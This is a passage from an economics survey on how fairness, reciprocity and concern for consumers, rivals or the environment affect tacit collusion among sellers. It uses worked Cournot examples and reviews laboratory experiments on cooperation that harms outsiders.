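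Fairness could also make collusion easier to sustain when sellers interact repeatedly. Suppose sellers with α = β = 0.25 agree to produce 3 each. A cheater dislikes earning more than its rival, so the temptation to cheat falls from 2.25 to 0.75. With a constant weight on the rival's profit, the punishment would also become milder. Here it need not, because both sellers earn the same amount once they have both retaliated, so neither the envy penalty nor the guilt penalty applies. If they return to 4 each, the critical discount factor is 0.27, compared with 0.53 for selfish sellers. It falls to 0.18 if they produce 4.29 each, the most competitive outcome possible in equilibrium given their envy. Even with the mildest one-shot equilibrium, 3.6 each, it is 0.51.

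Inequity aversion has more distinctive effects when sellers' costs differ. Suppose seller 2's unit cost is 1.5 higher than seller 1's. If both are self-interested, seller 1 produces 4.5 and earns 20.25, while seller 2 produces 3 and earns 9. If seller 1 has a β of at least 0.25 and seller 2 has an α of at least 1, there is another equilibrium in which seller 1 produces 3, seller 2 produces 4.5, and each earns 13.5. Customers pay the same price, but the less efficient seller now makes most of the goods, which wastes 2.25 in extra production costs.

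The evidence here is better. İriş and Santos-Pinto cite a 1993 experiment by Claudia Keser in which the high-cost player earned more, and the low-cost player less, than theory predicts for self-interested players. In a 20-period duopoly that Reinhard Selten and colleagues studied in 1997, players with different costs often tried to equalise their profits. It is less clear whether companies would do so, because teams run most companies, and in another experiment that İriş and Santos-Pinto cite, teams showed less inequity aversion than individuals.

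### Repaying kindness and unkindness

In Santos-Pinto's model of reciprocity, each manager has an idea of how much the rival could fairly produce. The manager puts a positive weight on the rival's profit if the rival produces less than that, and a negative weight if it produces more.

Suppose the weight is a quarter of the difference between the fair output and the output the seller expects from its rival. If both sellers think 4 is fair, they produce 4 each and reciprocity changes nothing. If they think 5 is fair, each sees the other as restrained and holds back in return, so they produce 3.58 each, with a margin of 4.85. If they think 3 is fair, each sees the other as greedy and retaliates, so they produce 4.63 each, with a margin of 2.74.

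Sellers who meet once and expect little restraint from each other charge high prices, while those who insist on cartel-like restraint end up closer to a price war. Santos-Pinto points out that an observer unaware of the managers' feelings would take the first pair for a cartel. İriş (2011), in *Four Essays in Behavioral Economics*, describes a related problem in repeated negotiations over pollution and tariffs. Reciprocal countries that expect a moderate amount from each other can cooperate more than self-interested ones, but reciprocity may reduce cooperation if they regard only very demanding policies as fair.

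The main result for repeated markets comes from İriş and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *Tacit Collusion under Fairness and Reciprocity*. They compare the critical discount factors of reciprocal and self-interested sellers who use grim trigger. Collusion is easier for the reciprocal sellers if they see collusive prices as kind, so that λ is between 0 and 1 while collusion lasts, and punishment prices as unkind or neutral, so that λ is zero or negative after collusion fails. İriş and Santos-Pinto work mainly with price-setting sellers of differentiated goods, but they find the same result when sellers set quantities.

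Suppose that in the quantity market λ is 0.25 during collusion and 0 after a breakdown. Goodwill cuts the temptation to cheat from 2.25 to 1.27, just as a constant weight of 0.25 would. But a round of collusion is now worth 22.5 to each seller, with 18 from profit and 4.5 from satisfaction at a cooperating rival's profit, while a round of punishment is still worth 16. The loss from a breakdown therefore rises from 2 to 6.5, and the critical discount factor falls to 0.16.

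The next table varies the two weights separately.

| λ during collusion | λ after a breakdown | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
| −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

Most of the drop from 0.51 to 0.16 comes from treating goodwill as a benefit that sellers would miss. A seller loses 6.5 in each round of punishment, of which only 2 is money. If the loss included only the money, the critical value would be 0.39. That is still well below 0.53, so this assumption affects the size of the result but not its direction.

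Reciprocity can also help altruists collude by making their threats to punish credible. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, players with a constant weight of 0.5 on each other's payoffs could not credibly threaten to defect forever. If the players are reciprocal and their weight drops from 0.5 to zero after a betrayal, the threat becomes credible, and by İriş and Santos-Pinto's formula it supports cooperation at any discount factor of 0.125 or more.

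Both conditions seem plausible. A rival who keeps to a cartel's terms gives up profit for the other members' benefit, so they could naturally see this as kind. The condition on punishment is fairly mild, since it allows sellers to regard a price war as ordinary business. There is also some evidence that people in markets punish conduct they resent. In an experiment by Huck, Wieland Müller and Normann, one firm chose its output before the other. When the first firm greedily chose a large output, the second could earn the most by cutting back, but it often produced more than the amount that would have maximized its own profit.

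Either condition could fail. Sellers may resent a cartel that gives them less than they think they deserve, which makes λ negative even during collusion. Or they may stay on good terms after a breakdown, perhaps because they accept that the punishment was deserved, which keeps λ positive. İriş and Santos-Pinto call the effect on collusion ambiguous in such cases. In the quantity market, the outcome depends mostly on how far λ falls when collusion ends. If it doesn't fall, reciprocity has the same effect as a constant rival weight. If it rises even a little, as in the last row of the table, collusion becomes much harder. İriş and Santos-Pinto consider such a rise unrealistic, because sellers would have to feel warmer towards a rival who is fighting them than towards one who is cooperating.

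A modest fall in λ makes up for the failure of either condition. Sellers who set λ at a quarter of the difference between fair and expected output break one condition if they think that 5 is fair, because they still see each other as kind after a breakdown. They break the other if they think that 3 is fair, because they see a rival who keeps to the agreement as merely doing its duty. Yet the critical discount factors in these two cases are 0.14 and 0.18, respectively. Resentment nearly caused a price war between the sellers who think that 3 is fair when they met only once, but in a long relationship it helps to keep prices high by making a breakdown so unpleasant for them.

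### Fair to whom?

All of these results assume that sellers compare themselves with other sellers. Fehr and Schmidt say that the right reference group is "ultimately an empirical question". For laboratory games they assume it is the players in the game, which makes sense when they arrive as equals and nobody else is involved. The choice is less obvious outside the laboratory. *Why social preferences matter* lists colleagues, relatives, neighbours and trading partners as possible reference groups, and a seller's trading partners include its customers.

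Suppose each seller in the quantity market ignores its rival's income and instead compares its own profit with the consumer surplus of half the customers, Q²/4, with α and β still at 0.5. When each seller produces 4, its profit and its customers' surplus are both 16, so neither penalty applies. This exact equality comes from the straight demand curve and the number of sellers. When each produces 3, the seller earns 18 while its customers gain only 9. A seller that compared itself with its rival would not mind this outcome. A seller that compares itself with its customers dislikes being ahead by 9, and it can raise both its own profit and their surplus by producing more.

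The range from 3 to 4.5 therefore disappears, and 4 each is the only equilibrium with equal outputs. In another equilibrium, one seller produces 7.5 and the other 1.5, but the margin is only 3. No equilibrium has a price above the self-interested level, because at any total output below 8 the larger seller is ahead of its customers and wants to expand.

Patience doesn't bring the cartel back. Producing 3 each is worth 18 − 0.5 × 9 = 13.5 to each seller, less than the 16 it gets from ordinary competition, so the sellers would turn down a cartel even if it were perfectly stable. Milder feelings make collusion possible but still affect how easy it is. If β is 0.1 and sellers compare themselves with each other, the critical discount factor is 0.44. If they compare themselves with their customers, it is 0.70. Self-interested sellers, at 0.53, fall between the two. (All three figures assume a return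 to 4 each after a breach.)

Customers don't always gain from being the reference group. In the example, sellers compare profit with consumer surplus and nobody has any other income. If customers are instead so rich that a seller always feels poorer than they are, then with α = 0.5 each seller produces 3.6 and the margin rises to 4.8, because a higher price narrows a gap that the seller resents. If customers are so poor that a seller always feels richer, a β of 0.5 brings the price down to cost.

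The number of customers also matters. A seller who compares itself with one average customer out of a thousand, and is always ahead, puts a weight of only about 0.001 on total consumer surplus when β is 0.5. It may be uncomfortable earning more than its customers, but cutting its price would do almost nothing to close the gap, so it charges nearly the same price as a seller without this discomfort.

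## Concern for consumers and for total welfare

A seller with a constant consumer weight, θ, counts every buyer's surplus, not just one average customer's, and the weight doesn't depend on who is richer.

### Prices when sellers meet once

In the quantity market, a consumer weight adds one term to seller 1's earlier calculation. For each extra unit it produces, the lower price gains buyers q₁ + q₂, and seller 1 counts a fraction θ of that gain. Its best output now satisfies

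(12 − q₁ − q₂) − q₁ − λq₂ + θ(q₁ + q₂) = 0.

If both sellers have the same weights, each produces

12/(3 + λ − 2θ).

With θ = 0.25 and no concern for the rival, each seller produces 4.8 instead of 4. The margin falls from 4 to 2.4, consumer surplus rises from 32 to 46.1, and the sellers' combined profit falls from 32 to 23. Total welfare rises by about 5.

In this formula θ counts for twice as much as λ, because a lower price hurts the rival only on the units the rival sells but helps buyers on the units of both sellers. A θ half as large as λ therefore cancels λ's effect on price. Two sellers with λ = 0.5 and θ = 0.25 produce 4 each, as self-interested sellers would. With n sellers, total output is 12n/[n + 1 + λ(n − 1) − θn], and θ must be (n − 1)/n of λ to cancel its effect. Ten sellers with λ = 0.5 would need a θ of 0.45, because each takes nine rivals' profits into account instead of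 one.

A seller can also care too much about its customers. When θ reaches (1 + λ)/2, price falls to cost, and any higher weight pushes it below cost. If λ is 0 and θ is 0.75, each seller produces 8 and sells at a loss of 4 per unit. Buyers then have a surplus of 128, but the sellers lose 64 in total, leaving total welfare at 64, no higher than under self-interested competition. At θ = 1, total welfare is zero because the sellers lose as much as the buyers gain. Each seller counts everything that buyers gain from a lower price but ignores the other seller's loss. With more sellers, a lower θ is enough to push price below cost. Ten sellers who ignore each other's profits price below cost at any θ above 0.1.

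Concern for total welfare avoids this problem because it puts the same weight, w, on the rival's profit and on consumer surplus. Each seller then produces 12/(3 − w). At w = 1, total output is 12 and price equals cost, which maximizes total welfare. The sellers don't care how they divide the 12 units. Weight on the rival's profit would raise the price on its own, but here it keeps the sellers from ruining each other to benefit their customers. When w is between 0 and 1, concern for the rival partly offsets the effect of concern for consumers. For example, sellers with w = 0.5 charge the same price as sellers who put a weight of 0.25 on consumer surplus and none on each other's profit.

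The direction of these effects doesn't depend on the demand curve being straight. *Dynamic behavior in a Cournot duopoly with social responsibility* uses isoelastic demand, in which a 1% price rise reduces sales by about the same percentage at every price, and also finds that more weight on consumers lowers the price and raises total welfare. The result changes if sellers set prices for identical goods instead of choosing quantities. Self-interest then already drives price down to cost, and concern for others leaves it there as long as both weights are below 1.

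Firms may also put weight on consumer surplus for strategic reasons. *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility* finds that when firms choose this weight before deciding how much to sell, they choose a positive one however many competitors there are. A firm that publicly commits to a positive weight will sell more, which leads its rival to sell less. In the running example, two selfish owners would each choose a θ of about 0.22. Because both do so, neither gains an advantage over the other, and each earns 12.3 instead of 16. Hamada's *A Duopoly of Strategic CSR Firms* likewise finds that profits are lower and welfare is higher when two such firms compete than when both maximise profit.

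### What the sellers would agree on

Sellers who care about everyone can still gain from an agreement. With equal weight w on the rival and on consumers, the sum of the two sellers' objectives is (1 + w) times their combined profit plus 2w times consumer surplus. Setting the effect of a small change in total output to zero gives

(1 + w)(12 − 2Q) + 2wQ = 0,

so the total output they jointly prefer is 6(1 + w). Without an agreement they would produce 24/(3 − w). At w = 0.5 these outputs are 9 and 9.6. The sellers prefer the lower one for any w below 1, because each of them, acting alone, undercounts the damage it does to the other's profit.

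But the output they agree on rises with w. When w is 1/3 or more, it is at least 8, which is what self-interested sellers produce when they compete. If the members of a cartel put a weight of 0.5 on everyone, their customers would pay a margin of 3, compared with 4 when self-interested sellers compete. The cartel's price therefore isn't supracompetitive, although it is higher than these sellers would charge without the agreement.

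For any pair of weights, the output the sellers jointly prefer is 6(1 + λ)/(1 + λ − θ). Under grim trigger, the critical discount factor is

(3 + λ − 2θ)²/[(3 + λ − 2θ)² + 4(2 − θ)(1 + λ − θ)].

| Sellers' concern | λ | θ | Margin without an agreement | Margin under full collusion | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 0.529 |
| Rival only | 0.5 | 0 | 5.14 | 6 | 0.505 |
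| Consumers only | 0 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 4 | 0.543 |
| Both, cancelling in a single round | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.8 | 0.507 |
| Everyone equally | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 | 4 | 0.516 |
| Everyone equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3 | 0.510 |

Concern for consumers alone makes collusion slightly harder to sustain, while concern for everyone makes it slightly easier but also much less harmful. A low critical discount factor therefore doesn't necessarily mean that buyers are worse off. Two groups of sellers can have nearly the same critical discount factor even though one would charge twice the margin of the other.

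The critical discount factor is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the gains and losses from cheating are. Self-interested sellers gain 2.25 by cheating and lose 2 in each round of punishment. For sellers with w = 0.5, the gain is 0.19 and the loss is 0.18, in units of their own profit. Both are more than 90% smaller, so the ratio hardly changes. But an expected fine of only 0.2 per round would be enough to make these sellers give up their cartel, while self-interested sellers would continue theirs. The standard calculation leaves out the costs of running a real cartel, such as secret meetings and legal risk, so concern for total welfare probably deters collusion more than the last column suggests.

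The weights in the fourth row cancel in a single round but not in a cartel. Sellers with λ = 0.5 and θ = 0.25 charge the ordinary competitive price when they act separately. If they collude, they raise the margin only to 4.8, because the agreement already accounts for the rival's profit and only the consumer weight holds the price down.

The results differ when sellers set prices for identical goods. A price war then brings price down to cost and gives buyers the full surplus of 72, which sellers who care about buyers don't much mind. With equal weight on everyone, the critical discount factor is (1 + w)/(2 + w), which rises from 0.5 for self-interested sellers to 0.6 at w = 0.5. With concern for consumers only, it is 1/[1 + (1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)], which is 0.73 at θ = 0.25 and approaches 1 as θ approaches 0.5. Concern for rivals alone lowers the critical discount factor in this market. The standard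 of comparison is also stricter here, because ordinary competition gives a margin of zero and even a mild cartel therefore leaves buyers worse off.

### Cartels of socially responsible firms

Economists usually study concern for consumers under the heading of corporate social responsibility. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Firms Ability to Collude*, Lambertini and Tampieri (2011) analyse two firms that interact forever, produce the same good and put weight on consumer surplus as well as their own profit. Their production also pollutes. The firms sustain collusion with either grim trigger or an optimal punishment, the most effective one they would be willing to carry out.

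An optimal punishment is typically short and harsh. In the running example, two self-interested sellers could respond to a breach by producing 5 units each for one round and then returning to 3. Each earns 10 in the punishment round instead of 18. If either seller does not take part, the punishment starts again. This scheme lowers the critical discount factor from 0.53 to 0.28. Sellers with θ = 0.25 can use a similar punishment, producing 5.6 units each, and their critical value is 0.30. The consumer weight makes collusion a little harder under either type of punishment.

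Lambertini and Tampieri also distinguish full collusion from partial collusion, in which sellers are too impatient to sustain their preferred price and settle for the best one they can sustain. They find that placing weight on consumer surplus is pro-competitive in both cases. In the running example, with a discount factor of 0.4 and grim trigger, self-interested sellers can sustain a margin of about 5.5, compared with about 3.5 for sellers with θ = 0.25.

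In an essay written with Mariana Cunha in *Essays on Collusion*, Mota (2020) extends this analysis to firms that may sell somewhat different products and for which each extra unit costs more to make than the last. Mota and Cunha confirm that when both firms have the same consumer weight, raising it makes collusion harder to sustain. With identical products, their formula gives a critical discount factor of 0.516 at θ = 0 and 0.545 at θ = 0.5. Firms value every outcome more as θ rises, but the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from continuing to collude.

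Their less familiar result is that an agreement between such firms can leave consumers better off than competition would. When one firm produces more, it reduces the other firm's profit but benefits consumers, whom the other firm also cares about. If the second effect is larger, each firm wants the other to produce more, and they agree to expand output. Mota also calls this collusion, although the firms use the threat of punishment to keep prices down.

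γ measures how similar the products are, from 0 for unrelated goods to 1 for identical ones. Mota's formulas imply that an agreement raises output when θ is above γ/(1 + γ). For identical products this threshold is 0.5, where the price already equals the cost of the last unit. The firms could still earn a profit up to a θ of 0.625 because their earlier units cost less to make, so consumers benefit only in the narrow range between 0.5 and 0.625, where the last units sell at a loss. For products halfway between unrelated and identical, the threshold is about 0.33, where the price is still well above the cost of the last unit. The result is more plausible for these products, though a firm would still have to value a dollar gained by its customers at more than 33 cents of its own profit.

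Mota, then, agrees with Lambertini and Tampieri about the sustainability of collusion. Equal concern for everyone instead makes collusion slightly easier in the quantity market because it includes a weight on the rival's profit, which the firms in their models lack. A company that describes itself as socially responsible could have either set of preferences, and which set it has determines whether the critical discount factor rises or falls.

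### Cartels that include a public firm

State-owned companies sometimes join cartels. Mota notes that in 2010 the European Commission fined eleven air cargo carriers, three of them partly state-owned, for fixing prices. In another essay in the thesis, Mota, João Correia da Silva and Joana Pinho study what such a cartel would do if its state-owned member cared about consumers.

The model has one private firm, which maximises profit, and one public firm, which puts a weight μ on consumer surplus and 1 − μ on its own profit. Dividing both weights by 1 − μ gives θ = μ/(1 − μ), so μ = 0.5 corresponds to θ = 1. The firms sell identical goods and again face rising costs. They have to bargain because their objectives differ. In the model, they choose the outputs that maximise the product of their gains over competition.

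The result depends on how much the public firm cares about consumers:

| μ | Equivalent θ | Total output, competition | Total output, collusion | Private firm's output | Public firm's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.25 → 0.20 | 0.25 → 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 → 0.33 | 0.50 → 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.70 → 0.38 |

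When μ is low, both firms cut output, as in an ordinary cartel. At about 0.39 the agreement changes abruptly, and the public firm shifts part of its production to the private firm. Between 0.39 and 0.5 the private firm expands by more than the public firm cuts back, so consumers gain. At μ = 0.4 the public firm accepts the agreement even though it gives up about a fifth of its profit, because consumers are better off. Above 0.5 consumers lose again, but mostly because they lose a subsidy. At μ = 0.6 collusion turns the public firm's loss into a profit and makes total welfare much higher.

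These gains arise because each additional unit costs a firm more to produce. When the firms compete, the public firm produces far more than the private firm and its last units are very expensive, so moving production to the private firm saves money. At μ = 0.5, the agreement doesn't change total output, but it splits production evenly and raises each firm's profit by a third.

In the running example, every unit costs the same, so moving output between the firms saves nothing. The sum of the two firms' payoffs is total profit plus θ times consumer surplus. For any θ below 1, that sum falls if total output rises above the competitive level, so no agreement to expand can benefit both firms. (At θ = 1, the public firm drives the private firm out of the market.) The case for tolerating a cartel with a public member therefore depends largely on how quickly costs rise with output, which an authority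 would have to check in each market.

A third essay in Mota's thesis reaches the opposite conclusion about consumers. In its model, the public and the private firm are retailers who buy an essential input from a monopolist. Their collusion always reduces output and hurts both final consumers and the monopolist, even though the public firm cares about consumers. The retailers pay the same price per unit of input, so they save little by shifting sales between them, which may largely explain the different result.

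The public firm's concern for consumers never makes the cartel easier to sustain than one between two profit-maximisers. The critical discount factor is 0.52 when μ is 0 and 0.76 when μ is 0.4, a value at which consumers would gain from the cartel. In agreements that benefit consumers, the public firm is tempted to cheat by producing more than its quota and the private firm by producing less.

A public firm can also affect a cartel that it doesn't join. According to Mota, Stefano Colombo found in 2016 that more public ownership of the outside firm may help the private firms collude, because the public firm expands output and makes a price war more damaging to them. But Correia da Silva and Pinho found in 2018 that privatising the outside firm always makes collusion easier.

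### When production pollutes

In the cases so far, higher output has always been good for society as long as price was above cost. This is not always true when production harms outsiders, such as people living downwind of a factory. Villena (2020) therefore treats firms that care about consumers separately from firms that care about the environmental damage their market causes.

Suppose each unit in the running example causes harm of h to outsiders. If a seller puts a weight η on that harm, its best output satisfies the earlier condition with ηh subtracted, and in equilibrium each seller produces

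(12 − ηh)/(3 + λ − 2θ).

A seller concerned with total welfare in the full sense gives the rival, the buyers and the outsiders a weight of 1 each. Total output is then 12 − h, and the margin is h. The price therefore equals the cost of making the product plus the harm it does, which maximizes total welfare.

With h = 6, these sellers produce 6 in total and charge the monopoly price. Welfare after subtracting the harm is 54 − 36 = 18. Self-interested competitors produce 8, and welfare is 64 − 48 = 16. Of the three cases, welfare is lowest when sellers care about consumers but not about outsiders. With θ = 0.5 and no other concern, they produce 12, and the harm of 72 equals the combined gain of buyers and sellers, so welfare is zero.

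When h is above 4, sellers who give everyone's welfare full weight charge a supracompetitive price without any agreement or threat, so an investigator who saw only the price would have good reason to suspect a cartel. The investigator could tell these sellers from a cartel by how they respond when a rival expands. If one seller raises its output from 3 to 4.5, a colluding rival produces more as punishment, while a rival concerned with total welfare cuts its output to 1.5 to keep total pollution at the level that maximizes welfare.

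An ordinary cartel is still not a good environmental policy. Two self-interested sellers who collude will produce 6 however large the harm is. Their cartel is better for society than competition only if h is above 5. At h = 2, welfare is 42 under the cartel and 48 under competition. Sellers who took everyone's welfare into account would produce 10, which would raise welfare to 50. Even when the cartel happens to restrict output by the right amount, the sellers keep the resulting profit.

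Concern for the environment and concern for consumers also affect collusion differently. In the published version of their study, Lambertini and Tampieri (2012) find that including environmental harm in the firms' objectives is anti-competitive under partial collusion and has no effect under full collusion. The running example has a similar pattern if we judge full collusion by the patience it requires. Suppose each seller subtracts 2 from its objective for every unit it produces itself. It then behaves as if a − c were 10 instead of 12. The critical discount factor stays at 0.53 because it doesn't depend on a − c. But sellers with a discount factor of 0.4, who can collude only partially, now produce 5.4 in total instead of 6.5. "Anti-competitive" refers to the lower output and higher price. Whether society is worse off depends on how much harm the missing units would have done.

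Some competition authorities have considered exempting agreements that promote sustainability. Schinkel and Spiegel (2016), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, give one argument in favour. In their model, consumers value sustainable products, and firms invest in sustainability before they choose prices or output. Firms invest more if they expect to coordinate prices or output later. Consumers may even benefit on balance, but only if the products are close enough substitutes. Firms need not care about others for this to happen, since a higher expected margin makes improving the product worthwhile.

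An experiment gives less reason for optimism about letting firms coordinate on responsibility itself. In Gomez Martinez (2024), *Can Collaboration Promote Corporate Social Responsibility*, pairs of participants acted as competing firms that could sell either a fair good or an unfair one that harmed a third party. Some pairs could agree on which type to sell but still had to compete on price. Only pairs with little concern for others used this option, and they did so to differentiate their products, which softens price competition. Those pairs sold more of the fair good, though there were signs that their customers were worse off on balance. Across all pairs, the option to coordinate had no significant effect on the share of fair goods sold, and the participants' own concern for others seemed to matter more.

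## Whether people hold back when cooperation harms outsiders

Theory alone can't establish whether people's concern for rivals, which encourages collusion, is stronger than their concern for buyers, which discourages it. Experimenters usually test this with a prisoner's dilemma, where two players gain by cooperating but each is tempted to defect, and add an outsider who loses when the two cooperate. Jacobson (2013), writing about groups that build projects such as dams at other people's expense, notes that many models of social preferences predict less cooperation when it harms outsiders, although a preference for one's own group may counteract that.

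### When holding back costs nothing

In *Gender and collusion*, a study published by the OECD, Haucap, Heldman and Rau (2021) formed groups of three from a German university's volunteer list. Two people acted as sellers, and each chose a high or low price once, without knowing anything about the other. The third represented a consumer and made no choice. The payoffs below include the €6 that everyone started with.

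| Prices | Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Consumer, baseline | Consumer, harm treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | €14 | €14 | €6 | €3 |
| Seller 1 high, seller 2 low | €8 | €16 | €6 | €6 |
| Both low | €10 | €10 | €6 | €6 |

The results cover 382 people, 258 of them sellers. In the baseline, where nobody else lost anything, 52% of sellers chose the high price. When two high prices cost the consumer €3, 38% did (p = 0.03).

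These sellers gave up no money by choosing the low price. A seller who expects the other to choose the high price gains €2 by choosing the low one, which costs the other seller €6 and saves the consumer €3. If sellers put a weight of λ on the other seller's payoff and θ on the consumer's, they match the high price only if 6λ is greater than 2 + 3θ. Self-interest and concern for the consumer both favor the low price, and only something like loyalty to the other seller favors the high one. The drop of 14 points therefore came from people who would have passed up €2 to cooperate, but no longer wanted to when cooperating would hurt a consumer. It doesn't show that they would have paid anything to protect that consumer.

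Concern for total welfare can't explain the drop either. Two high prices raise the sellers' combined income by €8 and cost the consumer only €3, so a seller who valued everyone equally would still cooperate with a cooperative partner. (In a typical cartel, buyers lose more than the sellers gain.)

Guilt is a more likely explanation. Haucap and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how prone people were to guilt and shame. Among women in the harm treatment, 22% of those who scored above the median chose the high price, compared with 52% of the rest. Engel and Zhurakhovska (2014), in *Conditional cooperation with negative externalities*, reached a similar conclusion from a prisoner's dilemma that did not mention prices. Harm to an outsider significantly reduced cooperation, and they argue that inequity aversion, reciprocity and a wish to maximise the total payoff cannot explain this. Guilt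 seemed strongest when the players both hurt the outsider and profited from it. Haucap and colleagues point out that the outsider in that game lost money if even one player tried to cooperate, whereas in their own experiment a lone high price hurt only the seller who chose it.

The same two researchers had earlier found, in *Oligopoly as a Socially Embedded Dilemma. An Experiment* (Engel and Zhurakhovska, 2011), that harm to a third participant made no difference to cooperation and that uncertainty about the gains from cooperating reduced it only slightly. When they took into account what each player expected the other to do, harm was even associated with more cooperation.

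An example with invented numbers shows how both statements can be true. Suppose that 70% of people who expect others to cooperate do so themselves, compared with 20% of those who don't expect it. If 60% expect cooperation, half of all people cooperate. Now suppose that harm to outsiders lowers the share who expect cooperation to 40% but raises the two rates to 80% and 30%. Half of all people still cooperate, although people with any given expectation cooperate more than before.

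Comparing only people who state the same expectation can understate the effect of guilt, because the expectation may be a result of the choice. Someone who defects out of guilt may afterwards say, or even believe, that the other player was going to defect too. The sellers in Haucap and colleagues' experiment stated their expectations after choosing, and those who expected cooperation were about 47 percentage points more likely to have cooperated. With expectations held constant, harm to outsiders had no effect on men's cooperation but still lowered women's by about 15 percentage points.

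On balance, the evidence suggests that people hold back somewhat in one-off games. The 2014 result supersedes a null result from the same researchers, and Haucap and colleagues later found the same effect with a new sample and a preregistered design.

One-off cooperation rests on fairly little affection for the partner, which probably makes it easier for people to hold back when cooperating harms outsiders. In Cox, Karam and Murphy's *Social Preferences and Cooperation in Simple Social Dilemma Games*, people played one-shot games with or without a human counterpart. They cooperated only slightly less without one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who cooperates because it seems decent, rather than out of concern for a particular partner, has good reason to stop when cooperating hurts somebody.

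### When holding back costs money

Repetition gives selfish players a reason to collude, so a player who holds back for an outsider's sake gives up income. Johnsen and Kvaløy ran a repeated game with 120 students at the University of Stavanger in Norway. The computer paired them at random, and after each round the pair had a 75% chance of playing another. When a match ended, everyone got a new partner. Each student played at least 31 matches, averaging about four rounds each.

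Half of the students played an ordinary repeated dilemma. The other half played for the same payoffs, but each time a student defected, the experimenters also paid 25 units to the university's student organization, which looks after student welfare and campus life. (The exchange rate was about 75 units to the euro.)

| Choices | Player 1 | Player 2 | Student organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both collude | 40 | 40 | 0 |
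| Player 1 colludes, player 2 defects | 12 | 50 | 25 |
| Both defect | 25 | 25 | 50 |

In the ordinary version, collusion benefits everyone involved because it brings in 80 units a round, while mutual defection brings in only 50. With the organization included, mutual defection brings in 100 and collusion is wasteful. The students saw the neutral labels A and B instead of "collude" and "defect".

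| Share choosing to collude | Baseline | Defection funds the organization |
|---|---|---|
| First round of the first match | 55% | 35% |
| All rounds of the first match | 44% | 23% |
| First round of every match | 49% | 57% |
| All rounds of every match | 37% | 48% |

The students held back at first, and both differences in the first match are statistically significant. With experience, the pattern reversed, and they colluded more when it harmed the organization. The overall gap of 48% to 37% is significant only at the 10% level, and the gap in first rounds across all matches is not significant. But when Johnsen and Kvaløy adjusted for the students' characteristics and for the round and match, the overall gap was 14 points and significant at the 1% level. The gap grew from 2 points in the first ten matches to 16 in the next ten and 21 in the last eleven. Pairs also spent more of each match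 in unbroken collusion when it came at the organization's expense.

These tests probably overstate how much information the experiment contains. The students took part in six sessions of 20 people, three for each version, and met only others in their own session. Johnsen and Kvaløy allowed for similarity among each student's decisions, but not for habits that spread through a whole session. Their earnings figures imply that students made about 29 to 33 units a round in the three baseline sessions and about 30 to 35 in the three where defection funded the organization. Students in one baseline session earned about as much as, or more than, those in two of the latter three.

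Johnsen and Kvaløy are more cautious in the published version (2021), where they write that harm "tends to increase" collusion and that experienced students cooperated at least as much as in the baseline. The safer conclusion is that concern for the organization soon stopped deterring collusion. It is much less certain that the harm encouraged it.

### How little concern it takes to prevent collusion

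The payoffs make it possible to work out what weights could produce these results. Let λ be a student's weight on the partner's payoff and θ the weight on the organization's. The three relevant outcomes are then worth the following to a student in each round:

- Joint collusion is worth 40(1 + λ).
- Defecting alone is worth 50 + 12λ + 25θ.
- Joint defection is worth 25(1 + λ) + 50θ.

The temptation to cheat is therefore 10 + 25θ − 28λ, and the loss from each later round of punishment is 15(1 + λ) − 50θ. Under grim trigger, this gives a critical discount factor of

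(10 + 25θ − 28λ)/(25 − 13λ − 25θ).

The 75% chance of another round takes the place of the discount factor, so collusion can last if the critical value is 0.75 or less.

| Weight on partner (λ) | Weight on organization (θ) | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.54 |
| 0.31 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.07 |

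Students who care nothing for each other can sustain collusion only if they value a unit for the organization at no more than a fifth of a unit for themselves. If that weight, θ, is 0.3, they like joint defection as much as collusion, so no amount of patience would sustain collusion. Caring about the organization makes cheating more attractive and the punishment less unpleasant.

A fairly modest bond is enough to undo this. For any value of θ, a λ about one and a half times as large brings the critical value back to 0.40, its value for selfish students. As with reciprocal sellers, a bond that ends with a betrayal lowers the critical value further than a constant one. With a λ of 0.2, the critical value is 0.42 if λ falls to zero after a betrayal and 0.54 if it stays constant.

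Expectations matter too, because a student who colludes risks getting 12 if the partner defects. If the only options are grim trigger and always defecting, a selfish student in the baseline does better with grim trigger when more than 27% of partners also use it. A θ of only 0.1 raises that share to 47%. In the first round of the experiment, 55% of students colluded in the baseline and 35% in the version with the organization. A student with a θ of 0.1 who guessed these rates correctly would have had reason to collude in the baseline and defect in the other version. By the last ten matches, more than 60% of students in the version with the organization were opening with collusion, which makes colluding the better choice even for a student with a θ of 0.1.

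So a small concern for the organization and some learning can explain why collusion started lower than in the baseline and then caught up, but not why it later rose above the baseline. Unless that later difference was just chance, harm to the organization must have increased λ itself.

### Bonds formed by shared harm

Johnsen and Kvaløy take their explanation from a 2017 model by Ulrike Malmendier and Klaus Schmidt. In that model, a person puts more weight on a partner's payoff if the partner is more generous than expected, and less weight if the partner is less generous than expected.

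If a student expects a partner to defect for the organization's sake and the partner colludes instead, the student earns 40 rather than 12 and sees that the partner put their relationship ahead of the organization. In the baseline, where students expect more cooperation, the same choice surprises them less and creates a weaker bond. If θ is 0.2, the surprise would have to raise λ above 0.31 for these partners to collude more easily than selfish students in the baseline.

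Johnsen and Kvaløy describe an experiment by Malmendier and Schmidt that supported the idea. Receiving a gift made people feel obliged to favor the giver, even at a third party's expense, and the effect was stronger than when no third party lost anything. Recipients had a new reason to care about the giver but had received nothing from the outsider.

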